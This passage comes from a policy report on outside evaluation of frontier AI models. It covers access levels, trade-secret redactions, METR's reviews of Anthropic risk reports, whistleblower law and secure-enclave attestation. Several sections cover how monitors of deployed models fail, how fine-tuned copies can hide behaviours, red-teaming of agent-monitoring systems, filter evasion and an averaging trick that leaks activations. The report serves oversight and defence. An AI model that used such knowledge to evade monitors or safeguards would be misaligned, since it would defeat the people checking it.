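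In another case, a contractor left a folder open to anyone on the internet. It contained guidance on which websites to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's models. There is no evidence that anyone misused it. Attackers did exploit third-party software in 2025, when they stole the access tokens of Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts. They used the tokens, which worked like passwords, to take large amounts of those companies' data.

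Only the LLaMA leak involved outside researchers with a model's weights, and Meta had sent them the files. An interface that kept the weights on Meta's servers would have prevented the leak. The contractor's folder contained instructions, not a model, and Drift was ordinary business software. These incidents are good evidence that outside partners make mistakes and attract attackers, but they don't show that evaluators who work through a restricted interface are likely to leak a model. Companies disclose few such incidents, however, as Hurel and colleagues point out, so the lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring.

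Evaluators can also do harm without leaking the weights. They might reveal ways around the safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to carry out a cyberattack. Someone who evaluates models for several companies may unknowingly pass one company's methods to another. Supervising evaluators takes time from security staff, who may already have too much to do.

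How much risk an evaluator adds depends on the access the developer already allows. If 100 employees can run their own code on the weights, five evaluators with the same vetting and the same limits add only 5 percent to the number of people who might betray the company. If the evaluators take a copy of the weights to their own office, the weights have to be protected in a second building, where the developer depends on the evaluators' security.

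### Which access is worth its risk

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, in work that Google funded, and rated how much each kind of access would contribute to each kind of harm. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access. "Low" means that the access contributes only indirectly. This is part of their matrix, and a dash means they gave no rating:

| What the evaluator can do | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Getting around safeguards | Accidental exposure |
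|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries and read outputs | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Change the internals, including by fine-tuning | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See the training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| See the developer's test results | – | Low | Medium | High |

The matrix is useful because it separates risks that people often lump together. For example, the experts rated queries as a higher risk than reading internals for getting around safeguards, even though evaluators can already query models. But the ratings don't measure how likely an attack is, and the experts didn't rate what an evaluator would learn. To decide whether access is worth its risk, a developer has to consider the ratings together with the experiments on auditing.

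Giving evaluators more control over queries looks like the best compromise. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, the three best techniques raised the investigator's success rate by 16 to 23 points, and none of them requires access to the model's internals. A developer could let an evaluator use the raw text format without revealing anything about the weights. The evaluator would probably find more jailbreaks, but finding them is part of an evaluator's job.

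Fine-tuning also looks worthwhile, despite its "high" or "medium" ratings for theft, tampering and safeguards. Tampering is dangerous when it affects the model that the public uses, but an evaluator can fine-tune a separate copy on the developer's servers, and the developer can delete that copy afterwards. Hurel and colleagues recommend this kind of isolated fine-tuning. The evaluator still learns how to remove the safeguards and has to keep that secret. The developer gets the most promising test for hidden abilities and a better idea of what a thief could do with the model.

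Reading a model's internals is harder to judge because the matrix groups very different kinds of access together. Hurel and colleagues use the labels AL1 to AL3 but include the weights in AL3. Charnock and colleagues, who invented the labels, list activations and gradients at AL3 and note that the weights can stay on the developer's servers. A "high" rating for theft makes sense for someone who can download the weights, but much less for someone who can see one layer's activations, or gradients for the input, under a strict limit on output. A complete record of activations falls in between, because an evaluator could calculate the weights from it.

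The experiments so far justify the limited version. Gradients helped when a model's explanation was false or missing, which is the situation that worries auditors. An evaluator can get gradients through an interface like RAND's, and none of these experiments required the auditor to take the weights away. An evaluator might still prefer to take them, because a developer that runs the computers can watch the tests and could swap the model. Secure enclaves may address that concern better.

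Access to the computers that run the model is the easiest kind to refuse. Hurel and colleagues rate it "high" for two risks, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended, and evaluators who study a model's behavior seldom need it. They also find that those two risks make every other kind of access more dangerous. Having passwords expire on the last day of an evaluation is therefore an easy precaution that doesn't hinder the evaluator.

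The most capable models need the deepest evaluation, and their theft would also do the most harm. A rule that gave evaluators less access to more dangerous models would leave them with the least insight into the models the public most needs them to understand. Restricted interfaces can allow deep evaluation without handing over the weights, but they take time to build. A developer that waits until the week before a release to start building one will be able to offer only ordinary queries or the weights themselves.

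### Tools that only the developer can use

Developers are starting to rely on tools that read a model's internals. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools that translate internal activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors the company runs on deployed models, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

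Outsiders mostly have to study such tools on open models. Sheshadri and colleagues used Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3, and Zhong and colleagues used a version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, partly because interpretability software for it already existed. Leading closed models are far larger and more capable, and a tool that works on a small model may miss things in a large one, or find things that weren't in the small one. A researcher with a customer account can't check whether this happens, because commercial APIs don't return activations.

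This gives the developer an advantage, because no one else can check its monitoring results. If Anthropic reports that a monitor found nothing wrong with a model, outsiders can't tell whether the model behaved well or the monitor failed, and they can't compare the monitor with a rival method. Secrecy does help security, because anyone who knows what a monitor flags can try to evade it. That is a reason to withhold the details from the public, but an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement could still measure how often the monitor is wrong.

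The evaluator could test the monitor without seeing any of the model's activations. The developer could make 40 copies of the model and let the evaluator fine-tune a hidden behavior into 20 of them. The developer's staff would then run the monitor on all 40 without knowing which had been altered, and the evaluator would count the misses and false alarms. Because the test is small, the monitor could plausibly miss up to 14 percent of such behaviors in general even if it caught all 20.

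Planted behaviors may also be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. The evaluator could add records of real misbehavior that the developer had already confirmed by other means, mixed with ordinary conversations. The developer would have to choose those records, so the evaluator should ask how the developer found them. If the monitor itself had found most of them, it would be likely to do well on the test.

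## Trade secrets and redactions in public disclosure

Most people will never examine a model, even through a restricted interface, so they rely on what its developer publishes. The law lets developers withhold some information. Trade secrecy is one of the permitted reasons, and it is among the hardest for an outsider to judge.

### What counts as a trade secret

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily find it out by honest means. California and the European Union use similar tests. A model's weights, a training recipe, or a list of data suppliers can qualify. So can the knowledge that a method failed, since it would save a rival from trying the same method.

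No office checks a trade secret claim in advance, and a court tests it only if someone sues. A patent examiner, by contrast, decides whether an invention deserves a patent, and the patent office publishes the invention. An outsider who doubts a trade secret claim has to argue that the information is already well known, or useless to rivals, without knowing what it is. If a developer redacts the share of its training data that other models generated, for example, a reader may suspect that every rival uses about the same share but can't show it without the number.

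The definition of a trade secret can also cover unfavorable findings. If a developer finds that its filter misses a fifth of dangerous requests, it can argue that the figure is valuable because it is secret, since a competitor with a better filter would want to know it.

A trade secret isn't automatically exempt from a duty to disclose. Trade-secret law mainly lets owners sue people who steal or leak their secrets. A legislature can still order a company to publish a trade secret, within constitutional limits, so whether the company can withhold it depends largely on what each disclosure law says.

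### What the public sees and what only regulators see

SB 53, California's law on the largest models, lets developers redact the safety documents they publish on the grounds listed earlier, such as trade secrets and cybersecurity. A developer that does so must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which limits how far a developer can use redactions to change a document's meaning.

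These duties give an investigator something to check later, but they don't require anyone to check it. A justification can be as short as "intellectual property", and the law doesn't set up routine review of the redacted text. Some developers also worry that the permission to redact is too narrow. As Martinez notes in the *American University Business Law Review*, it covers only published documents, although developers often hold information from partners under agreements that forbid disclosure.

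Some information goes to the state instead of the public. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists catastrophic risk assessments and critical safety incidents among the things developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests.

The EU's AI Act relies more on regulators. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The European Commission can also evaluate a model through an API or its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do so. Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer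 need it. The article protects trade secrets after a regulator receives them, but doesn't let a developer refuse to hand them over.

The Act also requires a public summary of the content used for training. Under one of its recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles, this summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, to protect trade secrets. For scraped websites, the Commission's template requires developers to list the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies. A newspaper can use this list to find out whether it was a major source. The summary reveals little about how the developer filtered the text or how often each part was used in training, which is probably worth more to a rival than the list of domains.

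The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, divides safety reports in a similar way. Developers give the AI Office the full report on a model and publish a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The Code also calls for independent evaluators to test the riskiest models before release. A developer can go without them if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluators. The Code doesn't define "appropriate" access, a gap that Charnock and colleagues tried to fill with their access levels. The Code is more specific about access after release, when it calls for giving some evaluators free access to the model's reasoning and to the version with the fewest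 safeguards.

| Rule | Anyone can read | Authorities can read | Can stay with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | The text behind redactions |
| California's AB 2013 | Summary of training datasets | The same summary | The datasets |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Technical documentation, on request | Whatever the authorities don't request |
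| EU Code of Practice | Summary of safety reports, where necessary | Full safety reports | Most of the underlying evidence |

### Explaining a decision without giving away the formula

A person turned down by an automated system needs much less information than a regulator does. The EU Court of Justice considered such a case in February 2025 (C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. EU data protection law entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy limited what it had to tell her.

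The Court ruled that the company must explain which of her personal data it used and how, in a form she could understand. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because most people can't understand a complex formula. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a rejected job applicant might learn that two more years of experience would have put them on the shortlist.

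If the company believes that even this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access and decides what the person may see. The Court also held that national laws may not impose a general rule excluding trade secrets from the right of access. Its interpretation binds courts throughout the EU.

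Having someone who has read the information decide whether it can stay secret solves much of the problem of contesting a secret from outside. The company still has reason to worry that explanations could reveal its formula. Suppose a credit score is a weighted sum of 20 facts about a person, with a fixed pass mark. An exact explanation of a change that would have been just enough to reverse the result gives one point on the boundary between acceptance and refusal. Twenty independent points determine the whole boundary, so 20 applicants who pooled exact explanations could recover the formula, apart from its scale. Rounded explanations, such as "about two more years", would make this much harder and would be nearly as useful to each applicant.

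The ruling is little help to people who want to study a system as a whole. It entitles a person to an explanation of an individual decision, and only if the decision was automated and had a serious effect. An applicant can't use it to find out whether the system rejects women more often than men.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide from an American policy group, explains that the summary must cover the data's sources and types, any intellectual property or personal information it contains, how the developer processed it, and the use of synthetic data. Unlike SB 53, the law has no clause that lets developers redact trade secrets, so xAI had to base its challenge on the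 US Constitution.

xAI argues that forced publication would destroy the value of its secrets and so take its property without compensation. The idea has some support in precedent. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court accepted that the government can take property by revealing a trade secret that it had promised to keep. xAI also argues that the law compels it to speak, and that it is too vague.

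The vagueness argument is in tension with the property argument. The law firm Goodwin (2026) points out that xAI acknowledges in its own complaint that the law doesn't specify how much detail a high-level summary needs. If a general description is enough, xAI may be able to comply without revealing any secret.

On March 5, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that he accepted xAI's right to sue, since California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but found its property claim too abstract. To succeed, xAI would have to show that the particular information it must publish qualifies as a trade secret. This puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas a reader of a redacted report has to contest a secret without seeing it. xAI could still meet that burden, because courts can examine confidential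 evidence without publishing it.

Another law firm, Jones Walker, stresses that the judge decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not whether the law is constitutional. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and CAIDP expected a decision by the end of 2026. Several groups filed briefs supporting California in July, among them Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), with 28 scholars and civil society groups. The Knight Institute announced another in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The institute exists to defend free speech, yet it supports a law that xAI attacks on free-speech grounds. It argues that large companies control what the public can learn about these systems, and that transparency laws can loosen that control.

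Hattingh, a commentator at the Institute for Law & AI, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have already published their summaries. This is evidence that a large developer can comply and stay in business, but not that readers learn much from the summaries. A developer that wanted to protect its secrets would have written them as vaguely as it thought the law allowed.

### An evaluator reads the full report

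A developer can let an outsider read what it has redacted and report on whether the redactions were fair. METR has done this for Anthropic since October 2025, when it reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models and found the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025).

In February 2026 Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The public version of its report had five redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) considered what each redaction covered, whether the stated reason for it was right, whether it fairly balanced Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether it affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

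Anthropic had labelled four of the passages as intellectual property. METR accepted the labels, although one of the four contained only commercially sensitive information. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR would have added "operational security". METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic to some degree without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. METR agreed with the report's overall conclusion but criticized some of the evidence behind it.

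The five redactions were a small part of what the public didn't see. METR asked about more than two dozen further points, and Anthropic answered in private. For example, Anthropic had used an AI system to scan its training tasks for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks, and that people had then done a basic check of those tasks. It also said that one test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, so the published score was probably too high. Neither fact was in the report, so neither counted as a redaction. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included them.

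A report with no redactions can still leave out a great deal. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covered an unredacted report but drew on evidence that readers couldn't see. SB 53 requires developers to justify their redactions, but that duty doesn't cover information they never put in the report.

METR's questions also improved the public version of the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic revised it in March, and METR then dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones.

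Anthropic had the right to veto the review, and METR reworded one point to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training. METR said it wanted to end such vetoes, but Anthropic still had one in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company had made no redactions. Four companies could each withdraw partway through METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). These rights make favorable reviews less convincing even if nobody uses them, because readers can't know whether a company would have allowed a damning one.

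### When the redacted evidence matters

In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

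METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public version in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

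The public sentence was true, but it was consistent with very different situations. What used to take a year would take ten months at 1.2 times the old pace and about six months at 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

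Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Brinsa reports that METR's main analysis of the benchmark evidence readers can see gave a factor of 1.9, but that other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also relied partly on evidence that readers can't see, and acknowledged that they had to trust METR "much more than would be ideal".

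Anthropic redacted the details on the grounds that they could help other developers speed up. This is a commercial reason, but it can also be a safety one if faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous. It is a good argument against publishing the evidence, but a weaker one against showing it to a public body in confidence.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for METR's full report in November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declined for the company on December 4, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial sensitivity doesn't rule out private disclosure to a committee that has to judge the risks.

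### Employees who speak out

An evaluator mostly sees what the company decides to show. Employees may know what it left out, but they usually sign confidentiality agreements, and the company can also sue them for revealing trade secrets. OpenAI went further, asking departing staff to promise never to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the condition after the news site Vox revealed it in May 2024.

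Several laws limit confidentiality agreements. US federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. AI safety problems often break no law, and the protection does not cover reporting those.

SB 53 partly fills this gap. A developer may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, and may not punish them for reporting it. Employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or the people responsible inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

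The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds the same problem may not qualify. It also doesn't cover outside evaluators bound by a confidentiality agreement. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident, so someone who discovers that a CV-ranking model treats older applicants unfairly would have to rely on other laws.

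EU law covers more people because its whistleblower directive protects contractors as well as employees. The AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. A person who reports to an authority and gets no adequate response can go public under certain conditions. The EU's trade-secret directive also protects people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest, and Article 78 of the AI Act preserves that protection.

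### Proposals for evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators should therefore see the unpublished material and publish their reasoned conclusions. They should own no shares in the company they assess.

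In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting such arrangements into US law. His plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to suit itself.

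Safety advocates had attacked Anthropic from the other side a month earlier, after Politico published a confidential bill the company was circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, they considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

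If anyone can act as an evaluator and the developer chooses which one to use, the developer can pick one that rarely objects to its redactions. Licensing evaluators would set a minimum standard, but a slow or expensive process could keep out new ones, and there are already few. A public body could instead assign evaluators to developers, which would remove the evaluators' incentive to please the developers they review.

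Evaluators inside a company would also need some power over what it publishes. METR had unusually deep access in the autumn, but readers still couldn't see most of its best evidence. A law could let the evaluator appeal a redaction to a regulator, who would read the passage and make the final decision on whether it contains a genuine secret that the developer can withhold. A data protection authority has a similar role under the EU Court's ruling.

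Evaluators with this much access become targets for attackers. METR's *Updates* (2026) mentions two security incidents that year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets needs security strong enough to protect them.

### Secrecy about safeguards

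Developers also redact descriptions of their safeguards. Details of a filter or monitor can help attackers evade it, and an attacker who knows which employees' accounts are unmonitored can target those passwords. Cryptographers usually design systems to stay secure even if an attacker knows everything except a secret key. A filter has no such key, so this principle is a poor reason to publish all its details.

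But secrecy also keeps outsiders from criticizing weak safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that outsiders learned of only because Anthropic disclosed it. The company thought that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors and used the unfiltered access. Anthropic used a model to search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to find weaknesses. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

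The case supports both secrecy and disclosure. Announcing the gap while it was open would have told attackers where to seek work in order to exploit it. But because the gap was secret, nobody outside Anthropic could press the company to close it, and the reassuring review came afterwards. An evaluator who could see which traffic the filters covered might have found the gap earlier, without a public announcement.

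Experience with internal monitoring suggests that outsiders find weaknesses that developers miss. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, involving a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, also revealed several. Both companies had capable security staff and strong reasons to find these weaknesses themselves.

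Some disclosures help attackers more than others. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 100, and the provider closes an account after three blocked requests. An attacker with one account has about a 3 percent chance of getting an answer before the account is closed. Publishing the miss rate doesn't change that chance, but publishing a phrase that reliably gets past the filter raises it to nearly 100 percent. Attackers could use the miss rate to choose which company to try first. But they can also learn that by experimenting, while customers and regulators have no safe way to measure the miss rate themselves.

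A developer can usually publish which uses a safeguard covers and how often it fails, while showing the exact rules only to evaluators. If the failure rate reveals a serious gap, the developer can tell the evaluator at once and the public after a fixed period, even if the repair is unfinished. Without this deadline, developers with the weakest safeguards could keep the gaps secret the longest.

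## Inspecting a model without handing it over

Even an evaluator who works inside a company has to trust it about some things, such as which model is running on its computers. The company has to trust the evaluator not to leak what they see. Engineers have developed several ways to reduce this need for trust, from locked rooms to cryptographic proofs. Some of these methods protect both sides' secrets, but others protect only the developer's.

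### Evaluators also have secrets

An evaluator who tests a model through its developer's API sends the questions to the developer's computers. If those questions later get into training data, the next model can score well by remembering the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence that about half were trained on leaked test questions. It also cites a study that found that leaks inflate the scores of larger models more.

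Such a leak may be accidental. Developers can promise not to keep the questions, and Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing on behalf of Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say such arrangements have long kept test prompts confidential. But an outsider can't check that a company has deleted the questions. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this is why the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzle test gave OpenAI's o3 only a "semi-private" version and withheld their fully private questions.

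Some test questions also contain dangerous information. A government's test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks may include details the government doesn't want to share with a company. Evaluators may also want to hide their marking methods, since a developer who knows them can train a model to satisfy the marker. Bucknall and colleagues call this two-sided conflict a mutual privacy problem, and found that most proposed solutions protect only the model's owner.

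### Research APIs

A research API offers evaluators operations that ordinary customers don't get. For example, an evaluator can request the activations of layer 20 for a set of prompts, or ask the developer to fine-tune a copy of the model on a file of examples. The developer runs these operations on its own computers and returns the results without sharing the weights.

Having the developer run the evaluator's questions and return the results protects the developer fairly well but requires the evaluator to trust it almost completely. The developer can read the questions, run a better-behaved model than the one it sells, or change the results before returning them. Under a proposed "flexible query API" that Bucknall and colleagues discuss, the developer must view and approve all of the evaluator's code.

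Approving operations one at a time doesn't fully protect the model either, because an evaluator can combine harmless ones. Suppose the API refuses to return activations for a single prompt and gives only averages over at least 100 prompts. An evaluator asks for the average over 100 prompts, a, and then for the average over the same prompts plus one more, b. The activations for the extra prompt are

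101b − 100a

By repeating this, the evaluator can collect exactly the data the rule was meant to protect. With enough of the activations entering and leaving a matrix, the evaluator can calculate the matrix's weights. Adding random noise to the averages would make this harder, but would also make the results of honest research less precise. A cap on the total amount of data that leaves is safer than a list of approved operations, because it also limits combinations of operations that nobody thought of.

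### Supervised rooms and locked-down computers

A developer can restrict what evaluators carry away instead of what they can do with the model, as in the isolated room that RAND suggests. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose using the kind of secure room found in nuclear, aerospace and intelligence organizations. These rooms also block sound and radio signals, and staff regularly search them for hidden devices.

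A cheaper option is a laptop that has no USB ports or printer and only displays work running on the developer's servers. An evaluator could still copy the weights by filming the screen, but this would be slow. A hidden camera recording 5,000 characters a second, at 6 bits each, would have to film continuously for more than two years to capture a 250-gigabyte copy. The evaluator could also leave with any know-how they remembered.

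Volkov and colleagues wrote partly in response to the January 2024 leak of a 70-billion-parameter model from the French developer Mistral. The leaker worked for a company that had received the model for product development rather than an audit, so the case is better evidence about the risk of sharing weights than about evaluators.

A room also does little to protect the evaluator's secrets, because the developer usually owns the room, the computers and the model. Volkov and colleagues suggest monitoring the laptops for unusual activity and locking them remotely. That is sensible security, but the monitoring would also show the developer which tests the evaluator runs. A room at a university could give evaluators more independence if the university controls the computers.

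Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use document rooms, escorts and screening, so developers wouldn't have to invent much. It is unknown how much these measures would slow AI research. Volkov and colleagues leave open whether working in a secure room would make evaluators 20 percent slower or ten times slower.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave lets the model and the test meet on a computer whose operator can see neither. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key that never leaves the hardware. But encryption alone doesn't tell an evaluator what the software inside will do with the test. Remote attestation lets them check this from a distance, as Trask and colleagues explain:

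1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognize the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before running it. The enclave also creates a fresh pair of encryption keys.
3. The evaluator sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the hashes and the enclave's new public key. The random number proves that nobody is replaying an old report.
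4. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software both sides agreed on. If the software is open source and always compiles to an identical file, the evaluator can calculate the expected hashes independently.
5. If everything matches, the evaluator encrypts the test so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it. The developer does the same with the weights.

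The enclave then runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed should have it, and shuts down. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer would have to work together to defeat this protection.

A matching hash identifies the software but doesn't make it safe. *Is private inference real yet?* gives a May 2026 example from RedPill, a service that runs AI models in enclaves. Some of its models started with software that let the operator log in remotely. The chip's measurement included that software, so customers could have seen the expected hash and still been exposed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of the evidence depends on an up-to-date list of approved software and on trust in the chip maker. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, NVIDIA says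 the protection on its H100, a processor widely used for AI, doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks.

Both sides may also need to hide some of their code. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side redact parts of its program, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. Such functions can add or multiply numbers, for example, but can't send data out of the enclave. Software can check that the hidden code uses only approved functions without showing the code to anyone.

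### The pilots so far

In 2024 Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tried the method with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. They used an enclave on an H100 and OpenMined's program PySyft, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The model was GPT-2, which is old and public, and the test used a five-row sample of a public biology dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the test took less than two hours to run. Anthropic could see the evaluation code, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the evaluators could see the model's architecture. The trial showed that a company and a government body could agree on a procedure, but neither had any real secrets at stake.

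A pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 involved real secrets, including the private weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model being tested. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested the model with unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators did not see the weights and Google DeepMind did not see the prompts or the answers.

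Trask and colleagues report that the procedure worked in the pilot, but they don't publish the model's scores. They also report three gaps. AVERI couldn't inspect some of the Google code that ran or check it against the approved list, because rewriting the model to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the operating system's files, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

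The last gap matters because Google was both the model's developer and the cloud provider. An enclave protects an evaluator best when those roles belong to different companies. The enclave protected AVERI much better than an ordinary API would have, but AVERI still had to trust the company it was testing. Running the model on another company's cloud would reduce that dependence, although Google would then have to trust a competitor's computers with its weights.

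Flash-Lite is also a small model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Google introduced it as the fastest and cheapest model in its 2.5 family. The pilot used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, which can hold fewer than 40 billion weights at 16 bits each. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 H100s, and Trask and colleagues list such clusters as a next step.

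They put the extra computation at less than 5 percent, a figure that comes from NVIDIA, not the pilot. In their experience, legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than the hardware. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved in the 2024 trial had to be online at the same time.

Hiding the test also prevents the developer from checking the questions for attempts to copy the model. The solution is to limit what leaves the enclave. If the only output is a score between 0 and 100, rounded to one decimal place, there are 1,001 possible results. Each run can then reveal at most about 10 bits of information through the score, even if the evaluator's code is malicious. In the August pilot, AVERI received the full answers because its staff had to mark them. This revealed more than a score would, but no more than a customer gets from the same number of requests.

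### Proving that customers get the audited model

A dishonest developer could give two models the same arbitrary label, such as "7F3A", but two different sets of weights won't have the same hash. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) combines hashes with enclaves to connect an audit to the answers customers receive.

Suppose the auditor's test produces a score of 94:

1. The developer loads the weights into an enclave and the auditor loads the test. The enclave calculates a hash for each, say 7F3A… for the model and C210… for the test, and runs the test.
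2. The chip signs a statement that model 7F3A… scored 94 on test C210…. The statement goes into a public log.
3. To serve customers, the developer starts a second enclave. Its software reads the statement from the log and refuses to load any weights whose hash isn't 7F3A….
4. A customer's software checks the second enclave's attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. The answer comes back with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the score of 94.

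If the developer loads a cheaper model, the hash won't match and the enclave will stop. If the developer answers from an ordinary server, it can't produce a valid signature. Neither the customer nor the public sees the weights or the test questions. A customer who gets a harmful answer can show the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that an audited model produced the answer.

Every retraining changes the hash, so a developer that updates its model weekly would need a weekly audit. The hash also covers only the weights. A developer can change how the same model behaves by adding a hidden instruction or turning off a filter, so the attestation has to include instructions and filters too.

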